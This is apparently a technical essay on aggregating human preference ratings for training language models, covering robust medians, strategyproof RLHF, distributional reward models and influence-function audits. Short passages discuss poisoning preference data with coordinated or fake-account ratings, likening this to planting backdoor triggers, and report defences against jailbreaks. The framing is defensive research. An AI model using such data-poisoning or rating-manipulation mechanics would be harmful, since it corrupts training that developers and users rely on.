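The median stops people from gaining by exaggeration, but one vote can still change it a great deal. Allouah and colleagues call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one person changes each result by at most L:

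|result with everyone − result without that person| ≤ L

The median fails this test when equal numbers of people vote for 0 and 1. Allouah and colleagues break the tie by taking the median closest to 0, so one more vote for 1 moves the result from 0 to 1, even with 50 million people on each side. For any L, we can place the two groups 2L apart, and one vote then moves the median by 2L, which exceeds the limit. The median therefore isn't Lipschitz resilient, even though its breakdown point is 1/2.

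With nobody between the two camps, nothing slows the median down. The quadratically regularised median, which Allouah and colleagues propose, adds a force that grows steadily. It chooses the z that minimises

z² / (2L) + sum of |z − score| over all voters

Wherever z doesn't coincide with someone's score, the slopes balance when

z / L = (number of scores above z) − (number of scores below z)

With 50 people on each side, z is 0. One more person at 1 makes the right-hand side equal to 1, so z moves to L. If L is 0.01, z reaches 1 only with a lead of 100 people.

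The general proof uses the same idea. Adding a person changes the total slope by at most 1 at any z, because the slope of |z − score| is always between −1 and 1. The quadratic term makes the total slope rise by at least 1/L for every unit that z increases, so moving z by at most L brings the total slope back to zero. Thirty people acting together can therefore move the result by at most 30L.

The limit also matters when very few people have rated a response. If the only rater is malicious, the median is whatever score that rater gave. Under the regularised rule, that rater can move the result by at most L from its default of 0.

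The same limit applies to honest people. If n people all give a response a positive score of t, the result is t or nL, whichever is smaller. With L = 0.01, five people who all give a score of 1 produce a result of only 0.05, and it takes 100 of them to reach 1. A small group may be the only people who know enough to judge replies about their own situation, but a strict limit keeps the result close to the default even when nobody disagrees with them.

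The regularised median also ignores a minority. With 60 people at 0 and 40 at 1, it returns 0, as the ordinary median does. But resilience doesn't require this. Allouah and colleagues also define a rule that clips every score to within L × N / 4 of a regularised median, where N is the number of voters, and then takes the average. For scores between 0 and 1 and L = 0.01, this rule is guaranteed to return the ordinary mean once 800 people have voted. If 480 of them answer 0 and 320 answer 1, the result is 0.4, which counts the minority's scores in full. With only 100 people in the same proportions, the result is 0.1, because the rule has to discount dissenters more when there are fewer voters to limit any one person's influence.

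### Equal votes and unequal stakes

A rater who barely cares about the answer exerts the same force as one who depends on it. This can leave the group worse off, as with the college-admissions assistant that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell imagined. Suppose nine applicants would each gain 1 unit of benefit if the assistant didn't mention the Pell Grant, and a tenth would lose 20 because she needs the money. Leaving it out would win by nine votes to one, even though the group would lose 11 units overall.

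The obvious remedy is to let people say how much they care, but then everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two actions. The first rater values only feature 1 and the second only feature 2:

| | Feature 1, valued by rater 1 | Feature 2, valued by rater 2 | Total |
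|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Action b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a program that maximises the total chooses a. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as the second rater likes it, the two opinions cancel and only feature 1 counts. The program then chooses b, which raises the first rater's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75. The paper proves that one such rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole, and that MaxMin-RLHF can also be manipulated.

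Ordinary comparisons don't solve this, because they reveal intensity only through how consistently people choose, and anyone can fake a strong preference by always giving the same answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with k raters and no further assumptions, any perfectly strategyproof method can leave people with only 1/k of the average benefit that the best policy would give them. Their proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Everyone else may want the opposite of what that person wants, and the two options may both be nearly worthless.

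Kleine Buening and colleagues' method avoids this result by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently. It fits a separate reward function to each rater and takes the median of each weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. This limits the influence of each person rather than each rating. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. They also prove that the policy approaches the best one as raters and comparisons increase, but only if the median weight approaches the average weight, which never happens with two camps of 60% and 40%. The method also gives the tenth applicant no more say than the others.

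To take stakes into account, a developer needs evidence that raters can't inflate just by changing their answers. For the Pell Grant, this could be the amount of money a student would lose. Someone then has to decide how much that money matters compared with the other applicants' annoyance, which can't be determined from the votes.

### Honest minorities that act together

Suppose a patients' association asks its thirty members to rate replies about their illness, and all thirty prefer replies that mention a drug's rare side effect. Their ratings arrive in the same week, concern one subject, agree with one another and contradict almost everyone else's. One person running thirty accounts to damage the drug's manufacturer could produce the same data.

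The organised group's members want to change the model, but their ratings are also sincere. A detector that flags sudden, uniform and unusual ratings would treat them as an attack. It would be more likely to miss a group with the same opinion that never organised, because its ratings would be spread over time.

A backdoor trigger works because the model learns that a phrase calls for a different kind of answer. It learns to be blunt with users who write "don't sugar-coat it" in the same way. A few consistent ratings can be enough to teach either behaviour, because few other ratings concern the same prompts. A defence that stopped models from learning how to respond to rare phrases from a few people's ratings would also stop them from learning what a recognisable minority wants.

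A per-person limit handles the association better than a detector does. If each member has one verified account, the thirty get thirty people's worth of influence, whether or not they coordinated, while the person with thirty false accounts gets one person's worth if the identity checks work. But patients may not want to reveal who they are, and the checks can't stop a company from paying thirty real people to vote.

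Developers can check a suspicious group of ratings by asking other people in the same position as the raters. They could recruit patients unconnected to the association and show them the replies without saying which one the thirty preferred. If these patients also want to know about the side effect, the campaign reflected a real preference. The same check works for a trigger, because people who use the phrase for their own reasons can say whether they want the answers it produces.

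## Training that keeps disagreement in the model

A limit per person stops anyone from outvoting the rest, but training still produces one score per response, even when people want opposite replies. Some methods instead learn how widely people's scores for a response vary, or learn several sets of scores. A robust loss is safer if the method can also link ratings to people, because a choice that contradicts all of that person's other choices is more likely to be a mistake than one that only contradicts the majority.

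### A range of scores for each response

In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's single score with a range. In the simpler of two versions, the model outputs an average μ and a variance v for each response, and treats a rater's score as a random draw from the normal distribution they define. The loss for a rating that prefers a to b is

−log Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(v_a + v_b)]

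where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The other version gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed list.

If 80% of raters prefer the gentle reply, the fraction in brackets must equal 0.84. A gap of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1 fits that vote as well as a gap of 8.4 with a spread of 10, so the model can learn the spread only from the responses' results across many comparisons. The loss also has a steep tail. At a gap of −5 and a spread of 1, the pull on the gap is 5.2, about five times that of the logistic loss, but it drops to 0.3 if the model widens the spread to 5.

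Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The training data didn't include which standard applied to each pair. Differences between responses accounted for 53% of the variation in the model's predicted scores, compared with 89% when it was trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that information affecting the ratings was missing.

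The researchers then used the range as a safeguard against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A standard reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. With the second version, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring by the average of the range gave 32%, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range.

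That caution is a drawback where tastes differ, because it could favor a bland reply that nobody minds over a gentle one that a fifth of users strongly dislike. Careless clicks widen the range just as disagreement does, and the method doesn't use annotators' identities to separate the two, so a robust loss would again have to discount both.

### Several reward models that split like the raters

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models, each with its own complete set of scores. They call the collection pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the models that score one response higher have a share of the total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. Each reward model then trains its own policy. With a single set of scores, a small β nearly removes the minority's preference from the policy. With separate policies, a small β only makes each policy favor its own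 highest-scoring responses more strongly, and the minority's policy keeps its weight.

The first model learns the observed vote shares, each later model learns what the earlier ones got wrong, and the program readjusts the weights after each addition. On four datasets, two to four models matched held-out vote shares better than any single reward model that always backs one response could. That comparison is somewhat generous because it leaves out the probabilities of a Bradley–Terry model, which could match an 80/20 split exactly. The real advantage is having separate policies. If the system picks one at random by weight, a fifth of users get a blunt reply, but they may not be the users who want one. Users could instead see several answers or choose a policy themselves.

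Each additional model needs another training run, and each pair needs several raters. If the true split is 80/20 and four raters vote, chance alone gives the observed share an average squared error of 0.16/4, or 0.04. Ignoring the minority and recording the split as 100/0 would give the same error.

Calibration also reproduces mistakes. If 5% of clicks on an arithmetic question are slips, calibration requires giving 5% of the weight to models that prefer the wrong answer. A developer could first correct the vote shares using a slip rate measured on repeated questions, but can't apply a robust loss within each person's ratings because the method doesn't track who gave which rating.

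Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop outlying reward models without losing too much calibration. Dropping them is meant to exclude policies that most people would strongly reject. A model counts as outlying if it disagrees too often with a randomly chosen person. Suppose an 80% majority and a 20% minority want opposite replies on one pair in ten and agree on the rest. The majority's reward model then disagrees with a random person 2% of the time, and the minority's 8% of the time. If calibration is perfect, the theorem permits a cutoff at three times the lowest achievable rate, or 6%, which would remove the minority's model. Dropping models by their distance from the population can therefore remove a whole viewpoint, just as a redescending loss can.

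### What no method can learn from anonymous pairs

Suppose 60% of votes favour reply A over reply B. This could happen if everyone prefers A by a reward gap of 0.41, or if 82% prefer A by 1 and 18% prefer B by 5. In the second case, B is slightly better on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average reward from anonymous pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data.

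Two ratings from the same person make an approximate correction possible. If people's reward gaps vary around an average g with variance V, the expected vote share is roughly

σ(g) + ½σ″(g)V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO keeps only the first term. To estimate V, the researchers train a second model to predict two choices by the same person together. Consistent dissent makes such choices coincide more often than independent slips do, so the correction isn't likely to mistake slips for dissent.

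Suppose half of the raters are indifferent and half prefer the gentle reply by 2, so the average gap is 1. Standard DPO would estimate it at 0.80, and the corrected version at 1.03. But the correction is an approximation and can make the estimate worse. If 80% prefer the gentle reply by 1 and 20% prefer the blunt one by 1, the true average is 0.60, but standard DPO estimates 0.57 and the corrected version 0.67.

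A loss can find the average reward exactly if every type of person rates every pair. If two of three equally common types prefer A by 1 and the third prefers B by 5, B is better by 1 on average. When one rater of each type judges the pair, all three agree only 7.5% of the time, but they choose B in 95% of those cases. In general, the odds that a unanimous verdict favors B are e raised to the sum of the types' preferences for B, with preferences for A counted as negative. That sum is the average preference times the number of types, so DPO learns the average reward if it trains only on unanimous pairs and multiplies each margin by the number of types.

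Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. This wastes most of the data. If ten types each chose at random, only one pair in 512 would remain.

A test of the loss used three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. But the test redrew the simulated choices until all three types agreed, so it left out the cost of collecting ratings that a developer would have to discard.

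As an alternative, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, relabeling the pairs with the average and then running DPO. This uses every rating but requires training and storing a model per type. A developer could use a robust loss for each type's model, provided it preserves the size of the gaps. The sigmoid loss would widen every gap as far as it could, which would make the average meaningless. The likelihood that accounts for flips would be a better choice.

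### Sorting people into types

Developers rarely know which type a rater belongs to. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, infer it with a method called EM-DPO, which alternates between two steps. It first estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type:

P(rater is type k) ∝ share of type k × product of the probabilities that type k's model gives to the rater's choices

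It then trains each type's model with DPO, weighting every rater's pairs by these probabilities.

Suppose 84% of raters belong to a gentle type and 16% to a blunt type, and each type's model gives a 95% probability to that type's preferred style. A rater whose first choice is blunt has a 78% probability of belonging to the blunt type, which rises to 99% if her second choice is also blunt. A single blunt choice among twenty gentle ones would barely affect her assignment, and a redescending loss within the gentle type would then give that choice little weight, since it is probably a slip.

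The researchers simulated users from four countries who each answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain (by 2.9 percentage points) and Pakistan (1.3), but less accurate for Indonesia (1.7) and Mexico (0.7). For all four countries, it produced a wider gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The method also has to train a separate model for each type of user, and it can group users poorly if its starting point is bad.

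Modelling each rater individually avoids having to group raters into types. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms for predicting individual people's ratings of text on 46 datasets. The algorithms did worse for people who disagreed more with others, but not significantly worse for people who had given fewer ratings. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because careless raters also disagree with others and nobody can predict random clicks. But the result suggests that even individual models serve sincere dissenters least well.

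*BA-DPO* (2026) is a compromise that estimates how much raters as a whole favour some attribute of a response, and how far each rater deviates from that. Using these estimates in training removed most of the bias that DPO picked up. A developer still has to decide which attributes count as biases and which as tastes.

A method can keep track of individual raters and still apply the robust step to the wrong group. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) describes its method as pluralistic, but the method compares raters of the same pair. It uses Tukey's biweight to find a consensus, ranks the raters by how close they are to it, and gives most of the weight to those in the middle of the ranking. If four raters say the gentle reply is clearly better and a fifth says the opposite, the fifth gets about 4% of the weight instead of an equal 20%.

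FGD-Align reached 90% accuracy on MultiPref pairs that raters agreed on, compared with 79.5% for DPO. On contested pairs, the researchers scored models by how close their probabilities were to 50%, regardless of how raters actually split. The model scored 0.920 before this training and 0.921 after FGD-Align, so the measure provides little evidence about whether training preserved minority views.

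### Three options instead of two

A developer with only one choice per person can still learn about differences in taste by offering three responses. Suppose a gentle, a middling and a blunt reply are compared in two populations. In the first, everyone is indifferent. In the second, half want gentleness and half want bluntness, and each step towards the preferred end is worth 2. Any two replies split the vote 50/50 in both populations. With all three on offer, the choices differ:

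| Population | Gentle | Middling | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two opposed camps | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The middling reply reveals the camps because few people in either camp choose it when their favourite is available.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that choices among at least three options can identify the full distribution of tastes, even if each person makes only one choice. The result assumes an unlimited number of people, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, enough variety in the responses, and no link between people's tastes and what they see. Choices between two options can also identify the distribution if each person judges many different pairs, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model.

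To test this, the researchers simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user make one choice. For the opposites, EM-DPO predicted 58% of preferences correctly with three options, compared with 52% and 55% with two. Three options therefore helped, but accuracy stayed well below that of models trained with the true personality labels, which reached 76% and 77%. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, which may account for part of the improvement.

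Robust training remains difficult when each person makes only one choice, because the type assignments are uncertain and there is no second choice to show whether an unusual one was a mistake. In the theorem's model, someone who clicks at random also looks exactly like someone who doesn't care.

### A worked example with 1,000 raters

Suppose 1,000 raters each judge twenty pairs of replies. In ten pairs, one reply to a nervous user is gentle and the other is blunt. In the other ten, only one reply gets a sum right. Of the raters, 800 always prefer the gentle reply, 150 always prefer the blunt one, and 50 click at random. The 950 who don't click at random always choose the correct sum. The prompts don't show which users want bluntness.

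On an average gentle–blunt pair, 825 people choose the gentle reply and 175 the blunt one. Of those 175, 150 are dissenters and 25 clicked at random. We can compare three kinds of training:

| Training | Fitted probability of the gentle reply | Ratings per pair that contradict the model | Sincere ratings among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings pooled, logistic loss | 82.5% | 175 | 150 |
| All ratings pooled, sigmoid loss | 100% | 175 | 150 |
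| Two types, sigmoid loss within each | 100% for one type, 0% for the other | about 19 | 0 |

The scores from the pooled logistic loss reflect both the dissenters' view and the random clicks. At β = 0.1, however, the policy multiplies the odds of the gentle reply by about 5 million, so hardly any user would see a blunt one. The pooled sigmoid loss removes the effect of the random clicks, but 86% of the ratings whose effect it removes on these pairs are sincere.

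Redescending losses don't have to do this. The 50 careless raters get half of the sums wrong, so the overall slip rate is 2.5%. If a developer puts this rate into the likelihood that accounts for flips, the fitted probability is 84.2%, exactly the gentle reply's share among the 950 attentive raters. This works because the careless raters slip equally often on both kinds of pair.

With two types, EM-DPO assigns each careless rater to the type that better fits their clicks, which puts about 29 in the gentle type and 21 in the blunt one. Roughly 19 of their clicks on each pair contradict their type's model, and the sigmoid loss discounts only those. A developer could do better by first dropping anyone who gets fewer than eight sums right, which would remove about 47 of the 50 careless raters and nobody else.

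The result depends on finding the right types. Suppose 15 of the 150 dissenters want gentleness after a bereavement and the other 135 want bluntness even then. With only two types, the sigmoid loss would treat those 15 people's choices about bereavement as mistakes.

### Comparing, repeating and varying the filter

Developers can check whose preferences any loss discounts, but they need ratings linked to the people who gave them. Such ratings are still scarce, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2 now includes individual annotations and calls on others to release theirs.

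A simple first step is to compare the share of each group's ratings that training discounts or deletes. In the worked example, the pooled sigmoid loss discounts none of the majority's ratings, half of the dissenters' and half of the careless raters'. But the dissenters' discounted ratings all concern nervous users, while the careless raters' are spread evenly over both subjects. Demographic groups may be too coarse for this comparison, since Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement within them (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity).

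Developers can then ask people to judge a sample of the discounted pairs again, mixed with pairs that training kept, to estimate how many of the choices were slips. With 100 repeated ratings from a group, the estimate would be uncertain by up to about ten percentage points. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated judgements can also help separate ambiguous items from stable personal tendencies and changes in context. Raters should rest before judging again, and some of the repeated judgements should come from new people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that if strain has affected raters' choices, a held-out test set from the same raters can't reveal the problem.

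Varying the threshold and checking the model's fit to each group's held-out ratings also helps. In the example of 20,000 ratings, pooled logistic training leaves the 250 wrong sums with the highest loss, 3.7, and the 1,750 choices of a blunt reply with a loss of 1.7. A filter that deletes the worst-fitting 1.25% of ratings removes only the wrong sums. One that deletes 10% also removes all the choices of a blunt reply, which are 1,500 dissenting ratings and 250 random clicks. The model would then fit the dissenters much worse and the majority better, so a developer who looked only at average fit could easily choose the wrong threshold.

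### Whose ratings moved the result

Influence functions can trace a reward model's behaviour back to individual ratings. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, calculate how a training rating affects the loss on a chosen validation set:

influence = −(gradient of validation loss) · (average curvature)⁻¹ × (gradient of the rating's loss)

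A positive value means that giving the rating more weight would make the model fit the validation set worse. The curvature matrix is too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers approximate it and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 ratings, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds.

They used a validation set of concise, helpful responses to look for raters who had favoured length over quality in Anthropic's data. People who checked the 100 most harmful ratings considered 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they considered 13 mislabelled. The method is therefore good at finding ratings worth checking, but deleting all 100 without checking them would have removed the 38 considered correct.

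Whether a vote counts as harmful depends on whose preferences are in the validation set. In the worked example, under the pooled logistic loss, one more vote for the blunt reply has an influence of +1.0 on the loss of a majority validation rating, which makes it harmful, and −4.7 on the loss of a dissenter's, which makes it helpful. If the validation ratings have the same 82.5/17.5 split as the training data, the effects cancel exactly. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses 100 randomly chosen validation pairs to decide which ratings to remove. To audit dissent, a developer should instead calculate influence separately for each group's held-out ratings.

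Adding up individual influences can also understate the effect of a group. Removing all 150 dissenters would raise the gap between the gentle and blunt replies by 1.95, from 1.55 to 3.50. Their individual influences add up to only 0.86, because each is calculated as if the other 149 were still there.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun et al., 2026) adds a term for how pairs of training examples jointly affect the quantity of interest. In six tests on small models, its estimates matched the results of retraining without a group much better than simple sums did. The new term corrects the estimate of how that quantity responds to a change in the parameters, but not the estimate of the change itself. In our example, removing the dissenters would raise the loss on a held-out dissenting rating by 1.78, but the simple sum predicts 0.71 and the corrected version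 0.76.

For a group this large, influence functions are better for finding ratings to investigate than for measuring their combined effect. The developer can then measure that effect directly by retraining the reward model without the group and comparing the scores.
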